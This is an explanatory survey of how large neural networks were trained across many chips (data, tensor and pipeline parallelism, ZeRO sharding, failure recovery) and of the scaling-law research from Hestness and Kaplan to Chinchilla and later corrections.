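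In tests, splitting a single copy of a network across more machines sped it up, but by much less than the number of machines used. A speech network with 42 million parameters ran fastest on eight machines, at only 2.2 times its speed on one, and slowed down beyond that because communication took up more of the time. An image network with 1.7 billion parameters ran 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one, about 15% of a perfect speed-up. The image network gained more from extra machines because each unit took its inputs from a small patch of the layer below, so the machines had fewer values to exchange.

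Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, trained a network of similar size with far less hardware, using only three GPU servers. They also trained one with 11.2 billion parameters in about three days, using 64 GPUs across 16 servers. Their main obstacle was the connection between servers. A GPU could compute a gradient for 250 million parameters in milliseconds per image, but copying that gradient (one gigabyte) to another machine took at least eight seconds over ordinary Ethernet. They used InfiniBand, a network common in supercomputers, which could carry a gigabyte in about 0.14 seconds at its top speed of 56 gigabits a second.

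The larger network was less accurate than one with 1.8 billion parameters. Its best unit for detecting faces was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the smaller network, and it was also worse at detecting cats. Communication remained a problem too. *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015) describes a 15-billion-parameter network for which memory and message passing were serious concerns even on the supercomputers of a US national laboratory.

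### Data parallelism

Running several copies of a model on different examples is called data parallelism. By 2017, researchers commonly kept the copies in step instead of letting each run at its own pace:

1. Every chip holds a complete copy of the weights.
2. Each chip takes an equal share of the batch.
3. It runs the forward and backward passes on its own examples, which gives a gradient for every weight.
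4. The chips exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Every chip applies the same update, so the copies stay identical.

If two chips compute gradients of −2 and −4 for the same weight, both update it using the average, −3. In principle, the result is the same as if one chip had processed the whole batch.

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, used this method at Facebook to train ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million parameters. Its gradients take up 100 megabytes, and averaging them requires each server to send about twice that. The backward pass takes about an eighth of a second, so the network must carry

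200 megabytes / 0.125 seconds = 1.6 gigabytes a second

or 12.8 gigabits a second, well within the 50 gigabits available. The exchange also adds little waiting time. The backward pass finishes with the last layer first, so the chips can average that layer's gradients while they compute those of earlier layers.

Training took 29 hours on 8 GPUs and one hour on 256. With 32 times as many chips, training was 29 times as fast, or about 90% of a perfect speed-up.

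### Why larger batches stop helping

Goyal and colleagues gave each GPU 32 images at a time, so going from 8 to 256 GPUs raised the batch from 256 images to 8,192. Over the same 90 passes through the data, training with the larger batch updated the weights only about 14,000 times instead of 450,000.

Each change to the weights therefore has to be larger. The researchers multiplied the learning rate, which sets how far each weight moves for a given gradient, by 32. When they left it unchanged, the network got 41.7% of test images wrong, compared with 23.6% for the small batch. Using the higher rate from the start gave an error of 24.8%, because large steps are unreliable early in training, when the weights change rapidly. Raising the rate gradually over the first five passes through the training data cut the error to 23.7%, almost the same as with the small batch.

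This worked only for batches of up to about 8,000 images. Larger batches increased the error, and training failed completely beyond about 65,000. *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) reports training the same network in 15 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, with batches of about 32,000 and several further adjustments. Accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 76.3% for Goyal and colleagues.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains why increasing the batch size brings diminishing returns. The gradient from a batch estimates the gradient over all the data. With a small batch, the estimate is mostly noise, so adding examples improves it a lot. Once the estimate is accurate, adding more barely changes it.

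They measure the turning point with the gradient noise scale. In its simpler form, this is the variance of the gradient from one example to another, summed over all the weights and divided by the squared length of the average gradient. The progress from one step is then

progress = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

If the noise scale is 1,000 examples, a step with a batch of 100 makes 9% of the maximum progress, a batch of 1,000 makes 50%, and a batch of 10,000 makes 91%. The first tenfold increase in batch size makes each step 5.5 times as useful, and the second only 1.8 times.

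Over a whole training run, the same reasoning gives a critical batch size, at which training takes twice the minimum possible number of steps and processes twice the minimum number of examples. Tripling this batch size would cut the number of steps by a third but double the number of examples, and therefore the compute.

The critical batch size ranged from about 20 for a small image network to probably more than 10 million for a system that played Dota 2. It was about 15,000 for ImageNet, the image collection used by Goyal and colleagues. The noise scale predicted these sizes only to within an order of magnitude, and other researchers had used batches of 64,000 on ImageNet with more specialised methods.

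The noise scale also grows during training, often tenfold or more, so it helps to start with small batches and enlarge them. GPT-3's batches grew to 3.2 million tokens, or about 1,560 passages of 2,048 tokens. If every chip needs at least one whole passage, data parallelism alone could have used only about 1,560 chips. Using more would have required splitting the model as well.

### The memory limit

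Data parallelism also requires each chip to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 2.8 terabytes during training, so storing it needs at least 88 V100s with 32 gigabytes each. Adding more chips through data parallelism would not reduce the amount each one has to hold.

The intermediate values of the forward pass can take up even more memory. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculate in *ZeRO* that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, needs 24 gigabytes at the same 16 bytes per parameter, and about 60 more for the intermediate values of a batch of 32 passages. Developers can reduce the 60 gigabytes to about 8 by keeping only some of these values and recomputing the rest during the backward pass, which takes a third more computation. In practice, ordinary data parallelism ran out of memory on a 32-gigabyte chip at about 1.4 billion parameters.

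### Splitting matrices

NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM* splits each layer's weight matrices across chips, a method called tensor parallelism. The feed-forward block of a transformer has two such matrices with a simple function between them. This function complicates the split because it must be applied to the complete sum for each hidden value.

Suppose two chips each compute part of one hidden value and get 3 and −2. The complete value is their sum, 1. If the network then applies a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the correct result is 1, but applying the function to each part separately gives 3 + 0 = 3. The chips would therefore have to exchange their parts before applying the function.

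NVIDIA's researchers avoided this by splitting the first matrix so that each chip computes complete values for some of the hidden units. Each chip applies the function to its values and multiplies the results by the matching rows of the second matrix. This gives it a partial sum for every output, and the chips add these sums together in a single exchange. Attention is easy to divide because its heads, which are independent sets of comparisons, can go to different chips. In total, each transformer layer needs two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

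A single V100 ran a 1.2-billion-parameter model at 39 trillion FLOP/s, or 30% of its peak speed. When an 8.3-billion-parameter model was split over eight chips, each chip ran at 77% of that speed. The researchers then combined tensor and data parallelism by running 64 copies of the eight-chip arrangement on 512 chips. The paper reports 76% efficiency for this set-up in its abstract and 74% in its main text. The total speed of 15.1 quadrillion FLOP/s matches the higher figure.

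Tensor parallelism works poorly across servers, because the chips must stop and wait for data from each other several times in every layer. In NVIDIA's cluster, chips within a server could exchange 300 gigabytes a second, while the links between servers carried 100. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used Megatron-LM to split a 40-billion-parameter model over two servers, each V100 ran at only about 5 trillion FLOP/s, less than 5% of its peak. This slowdown across servers was the engineering threshold near 20 billion parameters that may have contributed to the gap in model sizes.

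### Splitting layers into a pipeline

Developers can also put different layers on different chips, which is called pipeline parallelism. With four chips, the first handles the first quarter of the layers and passes its results to the second, and so on. The chips exchange only the values at the boundaries between them, so this method needs much less communication than tensor parallelism. But if the whole batch moves through together, three of the four chips are idle at any moment.

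Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, reduced the idle time by cutting each batch into smaller microbatches. As soon as the first chip finishes one microbatch, it starts on the next. The forward pass for four microbatches, A to D, looks like this:

| Time slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 | A | B | C | D | idle | idle | idle |
| Chip 2 | idle | A | B | C | D | idle | idle |
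| Chip 3 | idle | idle | A | B | C | D | idle |
| Chip 4 | idle | idle | idle | A | B | C | D |

Each chip works for four of the seven slots. The backward pass has the same pattern in the opposite direction. For K chips and M microbatches, the idle share is

(K − 1) / (M + K − 1)

which is 3/7, or 43%, in this case. With 16 microbatches, it would fall to 3/19, or 16%. Huang and colleagues found the idle time negligible when there were at least four times as many microbatches as chips.

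In their test with 32 microbatches, a transformer trained 3.5 times as fast on eight chips as on two, close to the 3.4 times that the formula predicts. An image network sped up only 2.9 times, because its layers required unequal amounts of work and some chips had to wait for others. The transformer still sped up 3.3 times on GPUs without fast connections, which suggests that communication between chips did not slow training much.

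The number of microbatches is limited in practice because a batch with many of them has to be large, and batches beyond a certain size waste compute. A pipeline also cannot have more stages than the network has layers, so *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* (2022) describes pipelining alone as impractical for the largest models.

Later systems reduced the idle time by giving each chip several separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block. According to a formula in *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022), two groups per chip halve the idle time. In the example above, the idle share would fall from 43% to 27%. The chips must pass values to each other more often, but *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) describes this as usually worthwhile because each transfer is small.

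### Sharding the optimiser's values

Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft removed the duplication from data parallelism. Ordinary data parallelism stores the same 16 bytes per parameter on every chip, although no chip needs all of them all the time. With their method, ZeRO, each chip stores only its own share of this data, called a shard.

The first stage divides the optimiser state, which consists of Adam's running averages and the master copy of the weights. Each chip updates its share of the weights and sends the results to the others. The second stage also divides the gradients, and the third divides the 16-bit weights themselves. In the third stage, each chip receives a layer's weights just before using them and discards them afterwards.

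| Divided between chips | Memory per chip for 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 GB |
| Optimiser state | 31.4 GB |
| Optimiser state and gradients | 16.6 GB |
| Optimiser state, gradients and weights | 1.9 GB |

The first two stages save this memory without extra communication. Chips usually average gradients in two steps. Each chip first adds up one slice of the gradients from all the chips, then sends its finished slice to the rest. ZeRO keeps the first step, but in the second, each chip sends updated weights instead of gradients. The third stage increases communication by half because the chips have to gather the weights for both the forward and backward passes.

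Microsoft's researchers tested the first two stages in combination with tensor parallelism inside each server. A model with 100 billion parameters ran on 400 V100s at over 38 trillion FLOP/s per chip, about 30% of peak. Between 64 and 400 chips, doubling the chip count more than doubled the speed, because each chip had less to store and could process more examples at once.

"ZeRO: Memory Optimizations Toward Training Trillion Parameter Models" calculates that a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 GPUs with all three stages of sharding, but that training it could take more than a year. Sharding solves the memory problem but doesn't reduce the number of operations. It also doesn't remove the limit on batch size, because each chip still processes its own examples.

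### Combining the methods

By 2021, the largest runs used several methods together. Tensor parallelism suits the fast links inside a server, while pipeline and data parallelism also work over the slower links between servers. Narayanan and colleagues combined all three to run a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs. Meta combined sharding with tensor parallelism for OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3.

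| System | Parameters | Chips | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | 8.3 billion | 512 V100 | 29 | 23% |
| ZeRO, 2019 | 100 billion | 400 V100 | 38 | 30% |
| Narayanan and colleagues, 2021 | 1 trillion | 3,072 A100 | 163 | 52% |
| OPT-175B, 2022 | 175 billion | 992 A100 | Up to 147 | 47% |

The A100 runs reached a much higher share of peak speed, though the newer chips and their larger memory may explain part of the improvement. The table also gives speeds only for when the system was running.

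### Hardware failures and the OPT-175B log

When chips work in step, one failure stops them all. Developers therefore save a checkpoint, a complete copy of the training state, at regular intervals. After a failure, they replace the faulty machine and restart from the last checkpoint, losing the work done since then.

Individual chips rarely fail, but large training runs use so many that failures are common. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) notes that one day on 4,096 GPUs equals over 11 years of use on a single GPU. *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two GPU failures a week during the training of a 176-billion-parameter model on 384 GPUs. At that rate, each GPU would fail about once every four to seven years, and a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure every three to six hours.

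Meta's later experience fits this estimate. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites 466 interruptions in 54 days during the training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 2.8 hours. That is one interruption per five years of GPU time, although the count includes causes other than hardware.

The best record from around the end of the decade is Meta's published log for OPT-175B. According to *OPT* (2022), hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and the team estimated more than 70 automatic ones. That is about one restart for every 1.6 years of GPU time, a worse rate than for BLOOM or Llama 3. The team also replaced more than 100 host machines, though the run needed only 124 at a time if each held the usual eight GPUs.

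For each manual restart, the team paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from a checkpoint. Sometimes the model's error began to rise even though the hardware was working. The team then went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* describe how live monitoring led the team to abandon an early full-scale attempt and continue with different settings.

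*OPT-175B*, an analysis of the log on Glenn Lockwood's website, estimates that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time. At that rate, two calendar months would include about one month of training. Even at OPT's best reported speed, the chips would have averaged about a quarter of their peak over the whole period. A chip-time estimate based on calendar days and the 47% from the table would overstate the training compute by a factor of nearly two.

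### Why chips were not enough

Specialists had to build and run these methods. Huang and colleagues called efficient ways of splitting a model "extremely hard to design and implement", and most worked for only one kind of network. Coates and colleagues had to write their own GPU code, and their first version reached less than a third of the chips' peak speed.

Mistakes could also go unnoticed. Goyal and colleagues warn that if each chip averages the error over its own examples and the chips then sum their gradients, the update is too large by a factor equal to the number of chips. Other such errors produce a network that trains normally but ends up less accurate than it should be.

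Microsoft measured the same type of GPU running at 5 trillion FLOP/s when tensor parallelism stretched across two servers, and at 38 trillion with ZeRO. At those speeds, a group without suitable software might have needed nearly eight times as many chips to do the same work. The comparison is rough because the two models differed in size and Microsoft was testing its own method against a competitor's.

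Publicly available software lowered this barrier. NVIDIA released the code for Megatron-LM, and Microsoft released part of ZeRO in a free library called DeepSpeed. With ZeRO, researchers could train models of up to 13 billion parameters without splitting individual layers or building a pipeline.

Software alone could not keep a long run going. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes developers taking turns on call to restart failed jobs by hand. Falcon's developers traced most hardware failures to GPUs with damaged memory. These GPUs did not always report an error and could return meaningless results, so the developers had to run test calculations on every machine before each start. A university group with a grant for computing time would still have needed people to restart jobs and test machines for weeks or months.

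Developers still split models in much the same ways. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* lists data, tensor and pipeline parallelism, along with expert parallelism, which places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Recovery from failures has become more automatic. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes training a 56-billion-parameter model on 6,144 GPUs with a service that identifies the faulty component and keeps it out of the next restart. The paper reports that this service made the average time between failures 3.3 times as long.

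Smaller runs need similar precautions. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 60 machines, with four more in reserve because hardware problems occurred almost every week. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) calls failure "the default" at large scale and describes separate recovery methods for a whole job, a single machine and a single process. *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), an Argonne National Laboratory course for supercomputer users, focuses on keeping a run going across the full machine and leaves most of the explanation of parallelism to an earlier lecture.

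## Why developers trained larger models

Each increase in size required more chips and more engineering, so developers needed a reason to expect the next model to be better. From 2017, researchers published measurements showing that error falls along a smooth curve as models, data and compute grow. These results gave developers good reason to keep scaling up. But the first widely used rule for dividing compute between model size and data was wrong, and most of the largest language models of 2020 and 2021 were too big for the amount of data they were trained on.

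### Error and training data

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how error depends on the amount of training data. They trained networks on subsets of a dataset, each about twice the size of the one before. For each subset, they searched for the model size with the lowest error on examples kept out of training. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

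In all four fields they tested, the error followed a power law:

error = a × (number of training examples)^−b

Multiplying the data by ten therefore always cuts the error by the same percentage, and the exponent b determines that percentage.

| Task | Exponent b | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting characters | 0.094 | 19% |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% |
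| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% |
| Classifying images | 0.309 | 51% |

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would mean falls of 68% or 90%.

More training data kept reducing the error. Better network designs lowered the error at every dataset size but did not make it fall faster as data grew. Two quite different designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent relating error to the amount of data.

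Benefiting from more data also required larger models. A speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. The best model size grew more slowly than the amount of data, with the word models needing about five times as many parameters for ten times as much text. Hestness and colleagues recommended growing data and compute as a lower-risk complement to searching for new designs, which often depended on "unreliable epiphany".

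The power law does not hold at every dataset size. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image networks did little better than guessing. Mislabelled and ambiguous examples must also set a minimum error that more data cannot reduce, though the networks did not reach that minimum on any of the real tasks.

### Error and compute

Kaplan and colleagues extended this approach to model size and compute in language models. They measured error as the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−3, or about 5%.

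The loss followed three power laws. Doubling the number of parameters cut it by 5% (an exponent of 0.076), doubling the data by 6% (0.095), and doubling the compute by 3.4% (0.050). Each law holds only while the other two quantities are not the bottleneck. For compute, measured in petaflop/s-days and spent on a model of the best size, the formula is

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / compute)^0.050

One petaflop/s-day of training compute gives a loss of 2.66. Ten petaflop/s-days reduce the loss by 11%, to 2.37, which raises the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token from 7.0% to 9.4%. Another tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by another 11%.

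The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, and the datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel, which suggested that larger models were not just fitting the peculiarities of their training data.

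Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. They found that the best model size rises with compute to the power 0.73, and the number of tokens with compute to the power 0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model about five times as large on about twice as many tokens. With a thousand times the compute, the model should be about 155 times as large but trained on only 6.5 times as many tokens.

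"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) advised training large models and stopping early. It found that larger models learn more from each token, so a large model stopped early could beat a smaller one trained until it no longer improved. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." It estimated that stopping with the loss about 10% above its final level, instead of the more usual 2%, required 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute to reach the same loss.

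"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also calculated that its laws must eventually fail. The training data would grow slowly as compute increased, so the loss predicted from compute would eventually be lower than the data could support. The paper estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction. The paper's own models were far smaller, but GPT-3, published a few months later, used more than a third of that compute.

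### What GPT-3 added

A lower loss justifies the cost of training a larger model only if it makes the model more useful, and Kaplan and colleagues left open whether it does. Brown and colleagues tested this with eight models, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. The power law relating loss to compute continued for another two orders of magnitude with only a slight departure.

They also tested the models with a new method, few-shot testing. Developers had usually adapted a language model to each task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples. In few-shot testing, the model's weights stay fixed. The input text contains a few dozen solved examples followed by a new problem, and the model continues the text. GPT-2 had shown some of this ability, but it answered only 4% of the questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

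| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| Natural Questions (factual knowledge) | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| StoryCloze (ending of a story) | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| HellaSwag (ending of a story or instructions) | 79.3% | 85.6% |

The earlier systems in the two question-answering rows had been fine-tuned and could look up documents. GPT-3 had to rely on what its parameters stored, but it still beat one of them. It did poorly on some other tests, including several on reading comprehension and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

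Larger models made better use of solved examples. On LAMBADA, showing examples in a fill-in-the-blank format raised GPT-3's score by 10 percentage points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. Across 42 tests, scores with examples rose faster with model size than scores without them. Some of LAMBADA's passages appeared in the training data, but Brown and colleagues found that this had a negligible effect.

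Critics of scaling had also cited results on LAMBADA. Doubling model size from Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG had raised the record score by only 1.5 percentage points, and one group of researchers argued that further expansion was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised the record by 18 points. Size does not fully explain the gain, because the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, when given examples, also beat the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG.

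The results encouraged other researchers to expect further gains. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several workshop participants thought the gains would continue in models much larger than GPT-3.

### The Chinchilla correction

Brown and colleagues trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, and most developers of large models in 2021 used about as many. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether that was enough. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best size for a given budget in three ways:

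1. They trained each size of model for several different lengths of time and recorded which had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Loss was high for models that were too small or too large, with a minimum between them.
3. They fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs.

In three estimates, the best model size rose with compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Model size and training data should therefore grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about three times as large and train it on about three times as many tokens. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

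The fitted formula shows what was wrong with the earlier models:

loss = E + A / parameters^0.34 + B / tokens^0.28

E is the irreducible loss, which remains even for a perfect model because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, list the constants in enough detail to calculate each part:

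| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Irreducible | Too few parameters | Too little training | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's size and data | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.693 | 0.062 | 0.221 | 1.976 |
| GPT-3's compute at 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1.02 trillion | 1.693 | 0.095 | 0.156 | 1.944 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.693 | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
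| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.920 |

Too little training added four times as much to Gopher's loss as too few parameters did. The constants apply to DeepMind's training text, so the first two rows are only estimates of how models of those sizes would have done on that text.

The 51 billion in the second row follows from the rule of six operations per parameter per token. At 20 tokens per parameter,

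training compute = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

At about 20 training tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP would have been enough for about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. OpenAI could have used the same compute to train a better model less than a third of the size. For 175 billion parameters to be the best size, it would have needed 3.5 trillion tokens and nearly 12 times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues give 3.7 trillion tokens for a model of that size in a table and 4.2 trillion in the text.

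In a large-scale test, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with Gopher's compute budget. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also outperformed the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on nearly every test they shared, and it needed much less compute to run than either model.

The comparison has some limitations. DeepMind also switched to an improved version of the Adam update method for Chinchilla and slightly changed how it split text into tokens. Chinchilla's larger training set was more likely to include some of the test material, and DeepMind did only these two large-scale runs. Still, DeepMind had predicted the result from its smaller experiments, and the difference was large and consistent.

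### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models, so a short run ended before the rate had fallen much. This made small amounts of training look less effective than they were.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found that this explanation was mostly wrong. They used more than 900 training runs to reproduce the older result and then change one part of the method at a time. The best model size grows as compute raised to a power, and the exponent is that power.

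| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Original method | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Matching the fall in learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the batch size and other settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted their published figure for batch size. Without the adjustment, theirs was 0.88.

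The errors all affected small models most. In the models of Porian and colleagues, leaving out the last layer, which scores each possible next token, missed about 10% of the compute for the largest model and about 90% for the smallest. Tiny models therefore seemed to use much less compute than they did, which made them look like the best choice when compute was limited. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so small models needed extra tokens to get through it. The fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens was also too large for them, leaving only a few hundred updates in a short run. Each problem made the best models at low compute look smaller, and in need of more data, than they should have, so the best size seemed to grow too quickly as compute rose.

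Pearce and Song reached a similar answer with almost no training. They took the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, removed embeddings from the parameter count, and simulated models of the sizes used in the older study. The exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters each and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters, but 0.74 when they left out embeddings. The two explanations overlap because GPT-style models often reuse the embedding table as the last layer. The discrepancy came from extrapolating a trend measured on models small enough for that table to affect the result.

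Porian and colleagues recovered the newer result in experiments that did not lower the learning rate. This does not fit a different explanation, still given in *Agentic Large Language Models*, that the error came from extrapolating from early stages of training, before the models had converged.

The newer study also had flaws. Its third method gave an exponent with an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and found the reported intervals implausibly narrow. Its corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.51, in line with the other two methods, so the correction strengthened the main conclusion.

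The gains from compute appear larger when the formula accounts for irreducible loss, the part no model can remove. Kaplan and colleagues left it out, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that doing so greatly underestimates the exponents. With it included, the exponents that Pearce and Song report imply that ten times the compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by 30% to 34%. The 11% cut from the older formula applies to the whole loss, most of which is irreducible.

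### Dense models after 2021

Dense models stopped growing in step with compute:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2021 | 530 billion | 0.27 trillion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
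| LLaMA 65B (Meta) | 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Llama 3.1 405B used about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3 but had only 2.3 times as many parameters. It was also smaller than Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from three years earlier.

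Meta trained Llama 3 8B on far more than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter because that ratio minimises only the training compute needed to reach a given loss. The same compute could have trained a model with about 77 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio. That model would have had a lower loss, but it would have needed nearly ten times as much compute per token in use. Training a smaller model for longer can therefore reduce total compute if the model has many users.

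Recent work supports the Chinchilla rule more than the formula behind it. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) again finds that the best model size grows with the square root of compute, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* finds that the formula generally fits training results worse than standard machine-learning methods do. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which had smaller errors than Chinchilla's when extrapolated to larger models or more data.

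Total parameter counts continued to rise in mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3, released in China in 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. The sizes of most leading closed models of 2026 are unknown.

### The case that scaling was unaffordable

Power laws also show how quickly the returns diminish. With an exponent of 0.050, halving a language model's loss would take about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Neil Thompson of MIT and his colleagues centred their argument on these diminishing returns in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, published two months after the GPT-3 paper.

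In theory, statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving the error takes at least four times the data. If the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the data, the model must also be at least four times as large. Compute depends on the product of model size and data, so it rises at least 16-fold. More generally, compute grows with at least the fourth power of performance.

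They then compared this with practice by collecting 1,058 papers in five fields and relating each system's error to its compute. On ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, compute rose with the ninth power of performance. Halving the error would take 512 times as much compute, with a 95% interval of 128 to about 15,000 times. Compute explained 43% of the variation in performance. In object detection and translation, the estimated power was around 50.

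The best ImageNet systems misclassified 11.5% of images and cost about $1 million to train. Extending the trend, Thompson and colleagues estimated that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times as much compute and cost about $100 billion. They did not expect anyone to pay this. They concluded that continuing to make progress in the same way would soon become unsustainable and that researchers would need much more efficient methods.

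The dollar figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. If compute grows with the ninth power of the reduction in error, cutting error from 11.5% to 5% takes about 1,800 times the compute and would cost around $2 billion. The factor of 100,000 matches a power of about 14, the result when compute was estimated from hardware and training time. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well and put the cost at $10^19, far more than the world's annual output.

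A later image model, Google's CoCa, allows a rough test of the projection. NoisyStudent, the leading system at the time, trained on about 1,000 TPU v3 chips for six days. In 2022, CoCa got 9.0% of ImageNet images wrong after training for about five days on 2,048 TPU v4 chips. If both sets of chips ran at peak speed, CoCa used nearly four times as much compute. A ninth-power relationship predicts a ninefold increase in compute for this fall in error, and a fourteenth-power relationship predicts an increase of about 30-fold. CoCa therefore needed less compute than projected, but it also learned from billions of captioned images, a change of method that Thompson and colleagues had allowed for. They had estimated that three years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute.

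The paper's economic judgement has held up less well, at least for language models, since developers went on to pay for runs with more than 100 times GPT-3's compute. The paper was right that each further cut in error would be expensive, which is consistent with the scaling laws. But small reductions in loss brought new abilities that developers considered worth the price, and a cost projection based on error rates could not account for the value of those abilities.

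### General methods, records and products

Researchers had not yet measured most scaling laws in the first half of the decade, so these laws cannot explain that period's growth. Many researchers had already concluded from experience that more computation improves results. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made this case in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly try to build human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first, but that general methods able to use more computation, namely search and learning, eventually perform better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

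The essay relies on selected historical cases, not measurements. A simulation by Thompson and colleagues illustrates how the pattern could arise. In it, only 10 of 1,000 possible factors affected the outcome. A model given only those 10 needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a flexible model given all 1,000 needed 175, even with a method that limited its use of irrelevant factors. But with enough data, the flexible model became more accurate than one whose expert designer had got a single factor wrong. Design still matters. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs, an older type of network, matched transformers of the same size on tokens early in a passage but did worse on later ones.

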